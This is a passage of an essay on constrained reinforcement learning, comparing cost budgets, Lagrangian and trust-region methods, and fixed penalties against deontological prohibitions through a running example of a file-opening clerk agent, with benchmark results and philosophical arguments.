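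Stooke and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the plain Lagrangian method, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and in one task a derivative term also removed the overshoot. Making λ move faster also reduced the oscillation, but at high speeds λ jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

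### Small steps inside a trust region

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, not only the final one, to stay at least approximately within the budget. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), starts from the current policy, π_k, and searches for the best nearby policy within the budget.

To predict how a change would affect reward and cost, CPO uses advantages. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy would get on average from the same state, and the cost advantage is the same thing for cost. Each update solves the problem

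maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The actions in these averages come from the new policy, but the states are those that the current policy visits, so the algorithm can estimate the new policy's reward and cost before running it. These estimates are surrogates for the true values, and they become unreliable if the new policy leads to very different states. The last line therefore keeps the new policy close to the current one, as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within a distance δ of the current one form the trust region.

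For a network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations. If x is the change in the parameters, g the slope of the reward and b the slope of the cost, the problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to (C(π_k) − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where the matrix H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until sample estimates show that it meets the constraints. This calculation also involves a multiplier, but CPO works it out afresh at every update, so it doesn't carry over a price that is out of date.

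Sometimes the current policy is so far over budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward.

Suppose p starts at 0.2 and the trust region lets it change by at most 0.04 per update. The first two updates are recovery steps, to 0.16 and 0.12. The trust region now includes a policy that meets the budget, so the third update takes p to 0.1, where it stays. A clerk that started by opening no files would also end up at 0.1, after updates to 0.04 and 0.08. CPO avoids the swings of the Lagrangian method, but it also trains a clerk that opened no files to open as many as the budget allows.

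Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring sign. Smaller steps reduce the possible excess, but the guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a total cost of 140 above the budget, although an agent that committed a violation at every step would have a discounted total of only 100. The bound also assumes that the update solves the surrogate problem exactly and that a feasible update exists. The second assumption fails when CPO needs a recovery step.

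For extra safety, Achiam and colleagues added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost for most of their agents. In their simulated tasks, CPO brought this adjusted cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, it seemed to be obeying the constraint until around the 350th update, when the four-legged robot learned to run and cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust.

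Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, point out that CPO and related methods can overestimate or underestimate the cost of continuing from a state, which makes the agent too cautious or too aggressive. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) projects an over-budget policy onto a nearby one that meets the constraint, so that every update has a solution.

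Recovery steps can also make the agent safer partly by steering it away from useful work. Wagner and colleagues prove this for a small problem with a budget of zero. In the clerk's version, the clerk first decides whether to enter the records room, where it can do useful work or open a private file. The best policy is to enter, do the work and leave the files closed. But if the clerk starts out doing each of these things some of the time, CPO can never make it more likely to enter the room, because entering raises the chance that it will open a file.

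### How well the methods keep to the budget

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around cluttered spaces. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or hitting a fragile object. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget in the experiments was 25, so a robot could behave unsafely in 2.5% of its steps.

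Ray and colleagues compared the methods on 18 tasks by measuring how far each agent exceeded the budget, relative to an agent trained with unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's excess was 2.6% of the unconstrained agent's, and CPO's was 59%. But PPO-Lagrangian earned only 24% as much reward as the unconstrained agent, while CPO earned 78%. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their results contradicted those Achiam and colleagues reported in 2017. They blamed approximation errors in CPO and suggested that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out the estimate of future danger that Achiam and colleagues added to the cost.

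The budget of 25 has remained in use beyond the original benchmark. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, released a larger set of tasks, including some with several agents and some in which agents receive only camera images. *SGPC* uses 25 as the default on eight of these tasks and also tries budgets of 15 and 5.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) kept the same number for a faster benchmark with eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times. The table gives the share of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty in which each method stayed within the budget, and the number in which it earned the most reward among the methods within the budget.

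| Method | How it handles cost | Within budget | Highest reward within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed rate | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Adjustable price with damping | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows when the agent exceeds the budget | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 |
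| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPO-Sauté | Makes the remaining budget part of the state | 25% | 1 |

No method came out best overall. PPO-Lagrangian kept to the budget most reliably but rarely earned the most reward, much as in 2019. Damping the Lagrange multiplier, which Stooke and colleagues had found helpful, made agents slightly better at their tasks but less reliably safe.

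Other recent work is less favourable to Lagrangian methods. In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian stayed above the budget for long periods, and the projection-based method also exceeded it. *CSPO* (2026) still treats oscillation and slow recovery as problems to solve. Each paper compares existing methods with its own new method, so its authors had less reason to tune the existing ones well. Tomilin and colleagues did tune them, and found that PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the budget under most settings. Their test was also more forgiving in one way, because the table covers only finished policies.

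### What "within budget" means

*CRAX* counts an agent as safe if its finished policy has an average cost below 25 over 128 test episodes. As in Tetteh and Fleming's example, a low average can still include episodes with very high costs.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs as well as the average for a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal. These figures come from training:

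| Method | Average cost | Cost that one episode in ten exceeds | Cost that one in a hundred exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |

CPO builds on TRPO, an unconstrained trust-region method. All four agents would meet a budget of 25, including the one that ignored cost. The constrained methods lowered the average cost but did little to reduce it in the worst episodes. The PID method had the lowest average of the four but the highest cost in its worst 1% of episodes.

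### Violations during training

A policy that keeps to its budget once trained may have committed many violations during training. Whether these matter depends on where the training happens. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. If the clerk practises on invented files, it wrongs nobody. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators cannot reproduce human behaviour well. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

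Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training. A run that meets the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 25 / 1,000, or 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met this standard could still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. They concede that standard algorithms with no memory of past experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Learning without any violations is much harder.

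Researchers disagree about how to count violations during training, and their measures give different results for the clerk's six-update cycle. The cycle's cost rate is 0.1, the same as if the clerk had opened one file in ten throughout. Ray and colleagues accept that a cost rate can hide large swings. Stooke and colleagues add up only the amounts by which the agent exceeds the budget, which gives 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2 per cycle.

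In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add up all the differences from the budget, including the negative ones. The clerk's cycle contains no violation by that measure, because the updates at which it opened no files cancel out those at which it opened too many. Yu and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions and under certain other conditions, an agent can keep this total to roughly the order of √T over T steps, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero as training goes on. This is a strong result about learning to meet an average, but a violation within the budget doesn't count as a failure under this measure or the other two.

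### The case for a budget over a penalty

The simplest alternative to a budget is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray and colleagues argue that this forces designers to guess, because they may know how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable but can't work out which penalty will produce it without training the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed penalty also does nothing to keep the agent within a limit while it is learning.

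The evidence supports their view that a penalty is hard to choose. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. In the 2026 comparison, a fixed penalty kept the agent within budget in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest, while PPO-Lagrangian did so in 88% and 100%, respectively.

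A budget also needs no adjustment when the rewards are rescaled. As Stooke and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the optimal policy the same but multiplies the right penalty by ten. If the clerk's employer starts to count rewards in cents instead of dollars, the penalty for opening a file has to rise from 4 to 400, while a limit of one file in ten stays as it is. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* extends the argument to tasks with several requirements, such as controlling characters in video games. A designer who tunes rewards by hand has to try several versions, and the agent may exploit flaws in each. If the designer sets a budget for each requirement instead, a Lagrangian method can find how heavily to weight each one.

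Budgets are also easier to audit than penalties. If a clerk may open at most one file in ten, an inspector can run the finished policy, count the files it opens and compare the count with the limit. The inspector would learn little about how often the clerk opens files from knowing only that it loses 4 points for each one. A limit also separates the agent's goal from what it must avoid. Ray and colleagues suggest that a cost function for hitting people would be useful whatever a robot was building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

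Critics reply that somebody still has to write a cost function and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s will make them easier to learn.

All these arguments compare a budget with a penalty, so they do not show that a budget is a good substitute for a prohibition. A prohibition is even easier to specify and audit, since a single violation shows that the agent has broken it. Ray and colleagues prefer a limit partly because safety requirements generally have a point beyond which reducing cost further makes a system no safer in any useful sense. That may be true of wear on a robot's joints, but for injuries to people the only such point is zero. Their paper begins by saying that robots should never injure people while exploring.

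Lagrangian and trust-region methods let the designer choose the budget, so it need not be 25. But Wagner and colleagues object that a positive budget is often a training setting that researchers adjust until the algorithm works. If so, checking the agent against the limit shows whether training succeeded, but not whether anyone had a reason to permit that many violations.

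## Does the constraint turn back into a weighted sum?

A cost budget is only partly equivalent to a weighted sum. A Lagrangian method trains an agent on reward minus λ times cost, which is a weighted sum, just like a fixed penalty. With the correct λ, this sum reproduces the highest reward available within the budget, but it usually fails to pick out the policy that earns that reward. If the two were interchangeable, the agent would commit a violation whenever the reward it gained exceeded λ times the violation's cost.

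### From policies to frequencies

The proof works with frequencies instead of policies. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Take the clerk with an endless queue and a discount factor of 0.9. If it opens each file with probability 0.1, the action "open" has an occupancy of 0.1. If it opens the first file for certain and none afterwards, the occupancy is again 0.1, because the first step carries a tenth of the total weight. This is why the two policies in the earlier example had the same reward and cost.

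The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that every policy, even one that depends on the past, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. The simpler policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the frequency of the state.

Reward and cost are both plain sums over these frequencies. The constrained problem therefore becomes a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions of the unknowns:

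maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here x(s, a) is the frequency to choose, which can't be negative, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The last line ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Szepesvári credits the result to Altman's book. Two policies with the same occupancy measure are the same solution to the linear program, even if they open different people's files.

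### Strong duality

For a given λ, let g(λ) be the largest value that any policy gives the Lagrangian, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). A policy within the budget has C(π) − d at or below zero, so its Lagrangian value is at least its reward, R(π). Therefore, g(λ) is an upper bound on the reward the agent can earn within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. Strong duality means that this lowest bound equals the best reward within the budget.

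For a clerk with one request and a budget of 0.1, the Lagrangian is

6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1) = 6 + 0.1λ + (4 − λ)p

If λ is below 4, the largest value comes from p = 1, and g(λ) = 10 − 0.9λ. If λ is above 4, it comes from p = 0, and g(λ) = 6 + 0.1λ. The first expression falls as λ rises and the second grows, so the bound is lowest where they meet, at the optimal multiplier λ* = 4. Both then equal 6.4, which is what the clerk earns by opening one file in ten.

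With finitely many states and actions, strong duality follows from linear programming theory, as long as some policy meets the budget. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for continuous states and actions too, crediting it to a 2019 paper by Paternain and others. They find it notable because the problem isn't convex when written in terms of policies, and non-convex problems often have a gap. Strong duality can fail without randomisation. If the clerk may use only deterministic policies, its best option within the budget is to wait every time and earn 6, but the lowest bound is still 6.4, which leaves a gap of 0.4.

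The optimal multiplier also measures how fast the average reward rises as the budget loosens. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.11 lets the clerk open one more file in a hundred and adds 0.04 to its average reward, a rate of 4 per unit of cost. Economists call this rate a shadow price. It depends on what the clerk gains from a file, not on what the owner loses.

A shadow price alone doesn't show that an agent trades violations for reward, because a budget of zero has one too. Someone who would never open a private file still gives up 4 points each time they refuse, and in that case the shadow price measures the reward lost by keeping the rule. The objection to the budget of 0.1 is that the clerk makes the trade for one file in ten.

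### Why the right price does not give the right policy

A designer who knows λ* still needs the constraint. Subtracting λ* times cost from reward merges the two into a single reward and defines an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári calls the belief that maximising this merged reward solves the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if the belief were true, every solvable constrained problem would have a deterministic solution too, but the clerk's problem has only randomised ones.

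At λ = 4, every value of p does equally well. The optimal policies therefore include the one the designer wants, one that exceeds the budget tenfold, and one that leaves the budget unused.

Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses among the three at random, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so she could play rock every time. But then Bob could switch to paper and win. Alice is safe only if she also chooses at random. The clerk's p = 0.1 is safe in the same way, because its cost equals the budget, so the term with λ vanishes and changing λ can't lower its score. If the clerk opened every file, raising λ would lower the score without limit, and if the clerk opened none, setting λ to zero would lower it to 6. A saddle point needs a policy whose score can't be lowered by changing the multiplier, and knowing the multiplier alone isn't enough to find one.

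We can plot each policy as a point on a graph, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. In a finite problem the points fill a region with straight edges, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line of slope λ upwards as far as it can go while still touching the region. It then touches at a corner, or along a whole edge if the slopes match. A budget is a vertical line, which usually cuts the upper boundary between two corners. The best policy within the budget is at the cut, and under a weighted sum it can at most tie with the policies at those two corners.

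Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. If only one policy does, maximising the weighted sum solves the problem. They expect ties to be common, because constrained problems often require randomisation and unconstrained ones never do.

Szepesvári thinks that an algorithm can still reach the right policy by small steps if the multiplier adapts faster than the policy. Most published methods that use two speeds adapt the policy faster instead. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, the policy settled when the multiplier adapted quickly but swung between its extremes when the multiplier adapted slowly. He says he had not seen a complete analysis of the approach he recommends.

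### A task that no fixed weights can specify

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the weights leave every choice open, which would be harder for a designer to accept than the clerk's tie between two actions. A robot moves among three places. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay put or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time at R1 and at least a third at R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. The solution is easy to find by hand. If the robot always picks between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place.

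If weights replace the two requirements, the robot earns 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step at R1 and λ₂ for each step at R2. When both weights are below 1, the robot returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half of its time there, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. When λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot goes to R1 and never leaves. When λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it does the same at R2. In the only other case of interest, both weights equal 1, so every step earns the same and every policy is optimal, including one that stays at R1 forever. The correct policy is also optimal in this case, but the robot has no reason to choose it over the others.

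Calvo-Fullana and colleagues remedy this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every possible set of multipliers. After training, the multipliers keep adjusting by the usual Lagrangian update, so the agent keeps switching between policies, each of which would be wrong if followed permanently, and never settles on the optimal one. Under certain conditions, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and its reward is within a small margin of the best possible. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements.

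For the clerk, the remedy starts λ at zero, raises it by 0.9 each time the clerk opens a file without consent, and lowers it by 0.1 each time the clerk waits. The clerk opens a file whenever the gain of 4 is more than λ. It opens the first five files, which takes λ to 4.5. It then waits until λ drops below 4, opens another file, and from then on opens exactly one file in ten.

Here the constraint has turned back into a weighted sum, but the weight, called the multiplier, changes over time. Each time, the clerk compares its gain with the current multiplier, which depends on the clerk's own record. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind. After the clerk has waited nine times, the multiplier is low enough for the clerk to open the tenth file. A side constraint rules out this kind of offsetting.

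### A fixed weight and a fixed budget

Even when a weighted sum and a budget agree, they agree only for one set of rewards. Suppose one designer fixes λ at 4 and another fixes d at 0.1. If the reward for opening a file then changes, their clerks behave very differently:

| Reward for opening | Gain over waiting | Files opened with λ fixed at 4 | Files opened with d fixed at 0.1 | Price implied by the budget |
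|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.01 | 0.01 | None | 10% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 3 | None | 10% | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | Any share (all tie) | 10% | 4 |
| 11 | 5 | All | 10% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 994 | All | 10% | 994 |

A fixed weight sets the penalty for each violation and lets the number of violations vary, whereas a fixed budget sets the number and lets the implied penalty vary. In the last row, where the temptation is enormous, the budget still protects nine owners out of ten, while the fixed weight protects none. This is the strongest reason to treat the budget as more than a penalty. In the first row, however, the clerk under the budget still opens one file in ten to gain a hundredth of a point, which even a tiny fixed penalty would prevent.

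The frequency of requests matters too. With a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, the clerk that gains 20 from some files and 4 from the rest acts exactly like the threshold clerk from the earlier comparison. So an ordinary penalty comes closer to threshold deontology than a budget does.

If exactly a tenth of requests are high-gain, the penalty of 10 also reproduces the best policy under a budget of 0.1. The constraint does reduce to a weighted sum in this case, because no other policy does as well under that penalty. On the graph, the budget cuts the boundary at a corner, and any penalty between 4 and 20 would pick out the same policy. But a small change in the share of high-gain requests ends this equivalence. The penalty implied by the budget jumps to 20 if they become more common and falls to 4 if they become rarer. Strong duality guarantees that some weight corresponds to the budget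 in each problem, but not that a designer could write down a single weight in advance and use it in all of them.

### Could a different reward function do it?

So far, the weighted sum has been reward minus a multiple of cost. A more ambitious attempt to eliminate the constraint would allow any reward function. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis suggests that this should work, because it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

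Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), tested this idea on problems with several objectives. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies from worst to best. They conclude that a single reward function that depends only on the current state and action can produce a given ranking only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the original rewards. A constrained objective does not produce such a ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the constraint.

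Suppose the designer ranks policies over the budget by how little they exceed it, and policies within the budget by how much they earn. As p goes from 0 to 1, the clerk's policies improve until p reaches 0.1, then get worse. But any reward function gives the clerk one number for opening the file and another for waiting, so the average reward is a straight line in p. It can rise, fall or stay level, but it can't rise and then fall.

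Skalse and Abate rank all policies because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one, so the order among imperfect policies matters. Under a weaker standard, where only the desired policy has to rank first, every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has a reward function that expresses it. A clerk that never opens a file without consent follows such a policy, and at the present gain of 4, a penalty of 5 is enough to produce it. But no reward function makes opening one file in ten the best policy without making every other policy equally good. An outright ban is therefore easier to turn into a reward than a budget is, so being hard to turn into a weighted sum can't be what makes a rule deontological.

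### The axiom that a budget breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain what goes wrong in terms of preferences. They consider an agent's possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and lotteries that give each history some probability. They prove that a reward function can represent preferences among these lotteries if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

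1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when the same chance of getting C instead is added to both.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
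5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to justify maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues introduce the fifth, which allows the utility of a history to be a sum of discounted rewards.

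A constrained objective can break independence. In Bowling and colleagues' example, lottery A earns 0.5 and just satisfies a constraint, while history B earns 1 but violates it, so A ranks higher. A third history, C, earns nothing and satisfies the constraint with room to spare. When A and B are each mixed equally with C, both mixtures satisfy the constraint. The mixture with A earns 0.25 and the one with B earns 0.5, so the order reverses.

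The clerk's preferences reverse in the same way. With a budget of 0.1, a clerk that faces a single request without consent would rather always wait than always open the file, because always opening it breaks the budget. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the owner has already consented. The clerk can then plan to open the file regardless, at an expected cost of 0.1, and it prefers this plan to waiting because it earns more. Whether the clerk opens a file without consent therefore depends on how likely the owner was to have consented. The same effect left rare medical records without protection.

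Allowing the reward to depend on the whole history would not help, because any assignment of utilities to histories, however complicated, requires the first four axioms, including independence.

Szepesvári concludes from problems like these that the reward hypothesis is too limiting, at least for tasks that begin with constraints. Bowling and colleagues instead say that constrained MDPs don't always respect their notion of goals and purposes. They agree on the mathematics but differ over whether to give up the hypothesis or to doubt that such a constraint expresses a coherent goal. For the moral question, the axiom matters more than this dispute. A budget isn't equivalent to a reward because it can make the agent's treatment of one person depend on the probability of situations that involve somebody else, and a deontologist has no wish to defend that dependence.

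An absolute prohibition conflicts with a different axiom, continuity. Suppose the clerk ranks opening a file with consent above waiting, and waiting above opening it without consent. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst of these be exactly as good as waiting. An absolutist who refuses any chance of a violation in return for a better result will reject every such gamble. A penalty of 5 makes the clerk act as the absolutist would in the situations it currently faces, but it doesn't give the clerk the absolutist's preferences, because a large enough gain would still make a violation worthwhile.

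### Consequentializing a prohibition

Moral philosophers have extensively debated whether a prohibition is just a goal in another form if a large penalty can produce the same conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "consequentialize" a moral theory by ranking outcomes so that an act brings about the best available outcome exactly when it is right, or permissible, under the original theory. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes roughly the claim that each agent should treat its own lies as infinitely bad.

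The words "its own" are essential, and Emet (2010) explains why in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*. John may not kill one person to stop George from killing two, and George may not kill one person to stop John from killing two. A single ranking of outcomes that supported both prohibitions would have to make one killing by John worse than two by George, and one killing by George worse than two by John. Two killings by George are presumably worse than one, so one killing by John would be worse than two by John, which is absurd. The ranking must therefore differ from agent to agent. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of an anthology on consequentialism, James Dreier argued in 1993 that it must also vary with time, since nobody may kill now to prevent themselves from killing later.

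The clerk's designer has already taken the first of these steps by writing a cost function that counts only the files this clerk opens, not those its colleagues open. Combining this cost function with a high enough fixed penalty gives a consequentialized version of the rule against opening private files.

Philosophers disagree about which moral theories can be consequentialized. Dreier argues that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that if every theory could be consequentialized, consequentialism would be empty, because it would rule nothing out. He defines maximising the good precisely and argues that several kinds of moral theory don't fit the definition. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard Kantian ethics and Aristotelian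 virtue ethics can't be consequentialized. It holds that a successful translation must yield the same verdicts as the original theory and be a substantive form of consequentialism, and that no translation of these theories does both.

A consequentialized prohibition has to forbid the same acts as the original. A budget of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition, because it lets the clerk open files that the prohibition protects. The philosophers' question applies instead to the fixed penalty, which can give the same verdicts as a prohibition over a wide range of cases.

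### The same verdicts for different reasons

Someone who thinks only verdicts matter can appeal to Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*. Portmore sees no real difference between saying that an agent has a weighty reason not to kill and saying that it ought to have the weighty end of not killing. He divides moral theories by whether they weigh the restriction against other ends at all. Those that do take the teleological approach, even if their supporters call themselves deontologists. Threshold deontologists belong in this group, and so would a clerk with a penalty of 10. Portmore argues that a consequentialist theory with Kantian values accommodates restrictions better than side constraints do.

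But a weighted penalty can also be restated as an absolute rule. Portmore points out that a side constraint can forbid a very specific kind of act. A rule might forbid killing an innocent person unless the killing produces at least a stated amount of good. This rule contains a threshold, but it is still absolute because no end justifies breaking it. Likewise, "never open a file without consent for a gain of 10 or less" has no exceptions, and a clerk that follows it can act exactly like one with a penalty of 10. If the same conduct can come from weighing or from an exceptionless rule, agreement in verdicts can't show that the rule was a form of weighing.

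Emet argues that the reasons for a prohibition matter. He assumes that if one outcome is worse than another from an agent's point of view, the agent should disapprove of it more. A consequentialized prohibition then implies that John should disapprove more of his own single murder than of George's two. Emet finds this self-centred, like preferring to help a stranger personally over letting someone else help the stranger slightly more. A more plausible defence of the prohibition would start from the victim, who has a claim not to be treated this way. On that defence, John's special concern with his own conduct follows from what he owes the victim, not from any special importance of his own wrongdoing. Emet doesn't claim that this defence succeeds, only that a ranking of outcomes leaves it out.

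Treating violations as infinitely bad creates another problem. Emet notes that if every killing were infinitely bad for everyone, a million killings would be no worse than one. The same would apply to an agent's own violations. Once a clerk had opened one file, opening the rest would count as no worse, whereas a prohibition would still protect the other files' owners. A finite penalty avoids this problem, but a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty.

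Portmore draws on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for anything of equal price, while a person has dignity, which has no equivalent, so no gain compensates for sacrificing it. He thinks only an absolute side constraint captures this idea. A penalty literally gives the clerk a price. A budget limits how many exchanges the clerk can make, but the clerk still makes them, at prices that can be as high as 994 or as low as 0.01.

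The difference in reasons also has practical consequences for a machine. One clerk incurs a penalty of 5 for opening a file without consent, while another doesn't have that action available. If the gain from opening a file is 4, neither clerk opens any, and an inspector watching them would see no difference. If the gain rises to 6, the first clerk opens every file and the second still opens none. A designer usually can't foresee every gain an agent will encounter, so it matters why the agent refrained in the cases someone checked.

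If the penalty were larger than any possible gain, this difference would disappear as well. The two clerks would then differ only in how their designers could explain them to an owner. The first designer would say that opening the file was not worth the penalty, and the second would say that the clerk had no right to open it. Emet's complaint about self-centredness is hard to apply to the clerk, which may have no attitudes towards its own wrongdoing or anyone else's. It applies more naturally to the first designer, who explains the clerk's behaviour without mentioning the owner.

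## May the agent commit one violation now to avoid more later?

If a cost function counts only the agent's own forbidden acts, the agent can't reduce its cost by committing one to stop other people from committing more. But a CMDP adds up the agent's costs over time, so it can require the agent to commit one violation now to avoid several of its own later. Deontologists disagree about whether that trade is permissible. Whether the CMDP requires it also depends on how heavily the designer discounts later costs, and on whether the costs attach to acts or to their results.

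### The paradox of deontology

A side constraint can forbid an act even when the act would reduce the total number of violations of that constraint and have no other morally relevant effect. Scheffler (1985) finds this puzzling and asks in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

Scheffler traces the puzzle to what he calls maximizing rationality. If someone wants a goal achieved and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. Consequentialists, egoists and almost everyone else in daily life rely on this idea, which is why the puzzle also troubles people who reject consequentialism.

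Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by denying that the result of an unjust act can meaningfully count as a "better state of affairs". On her view, comparing outcomes belongs to benevolence, which operates only within the limits that justice sets. Scheffler replies that the puzzle arises as soon as we can count the violations and agree that it would be morally preferable for none to occur, even if we never compare whole outcomes.

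Appealing to a further value does not solve the deontologist's problem either. Suppose she objects that killing one person to save five fails to respect the one. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, point out that a consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad, and then ask about a case in which treating one person disrespectfully would prevent two others from being treated the same way. A designer who adds a cost for disrespect has the same problem if the cost counts disrespect by anyone, because the agent can then lower the total by showing disrespect once to prevent two other instances of it.

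### Counting only the agent's own violations

Deontologists usually answer that constraints are agent-relative, so each agent has a special concern with its own violations. A cost function can reflect this. Suppose a colleague will open five files tomorrow unless the clerk opens one today. If the cost function counts only the files that the clerk opens, opening today's file costs 1 and leaving it closed costs nothing. If it counts files that anyone opens, leaving today's file closed costs 5 × 0.9, or 4.5, so opening it has the lower cost.

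Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, compares deontological agents to key account managers in a firm. Each manager is responsible for one account and may help with the others, but not if that means serious losses in their own. Consequentialists all manage a single shared account. A cost total for one clerk works like a separate account, while a single total for a team of clerks would work like the shared one. Schuessler uses the comparison to answer the charge that deontologists care too much about their own moral purity. A manager who looks after one account isn't being selfish, because the money in every account belongs to the firm.

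An agent-relative cost removes one reason to open today's file but doesn't forbid opening it. If the clerk loses reward whenever a colleague opens a file, it can still gain by stopping the colleague, and a positive budget may allow it to open today's file to do so.

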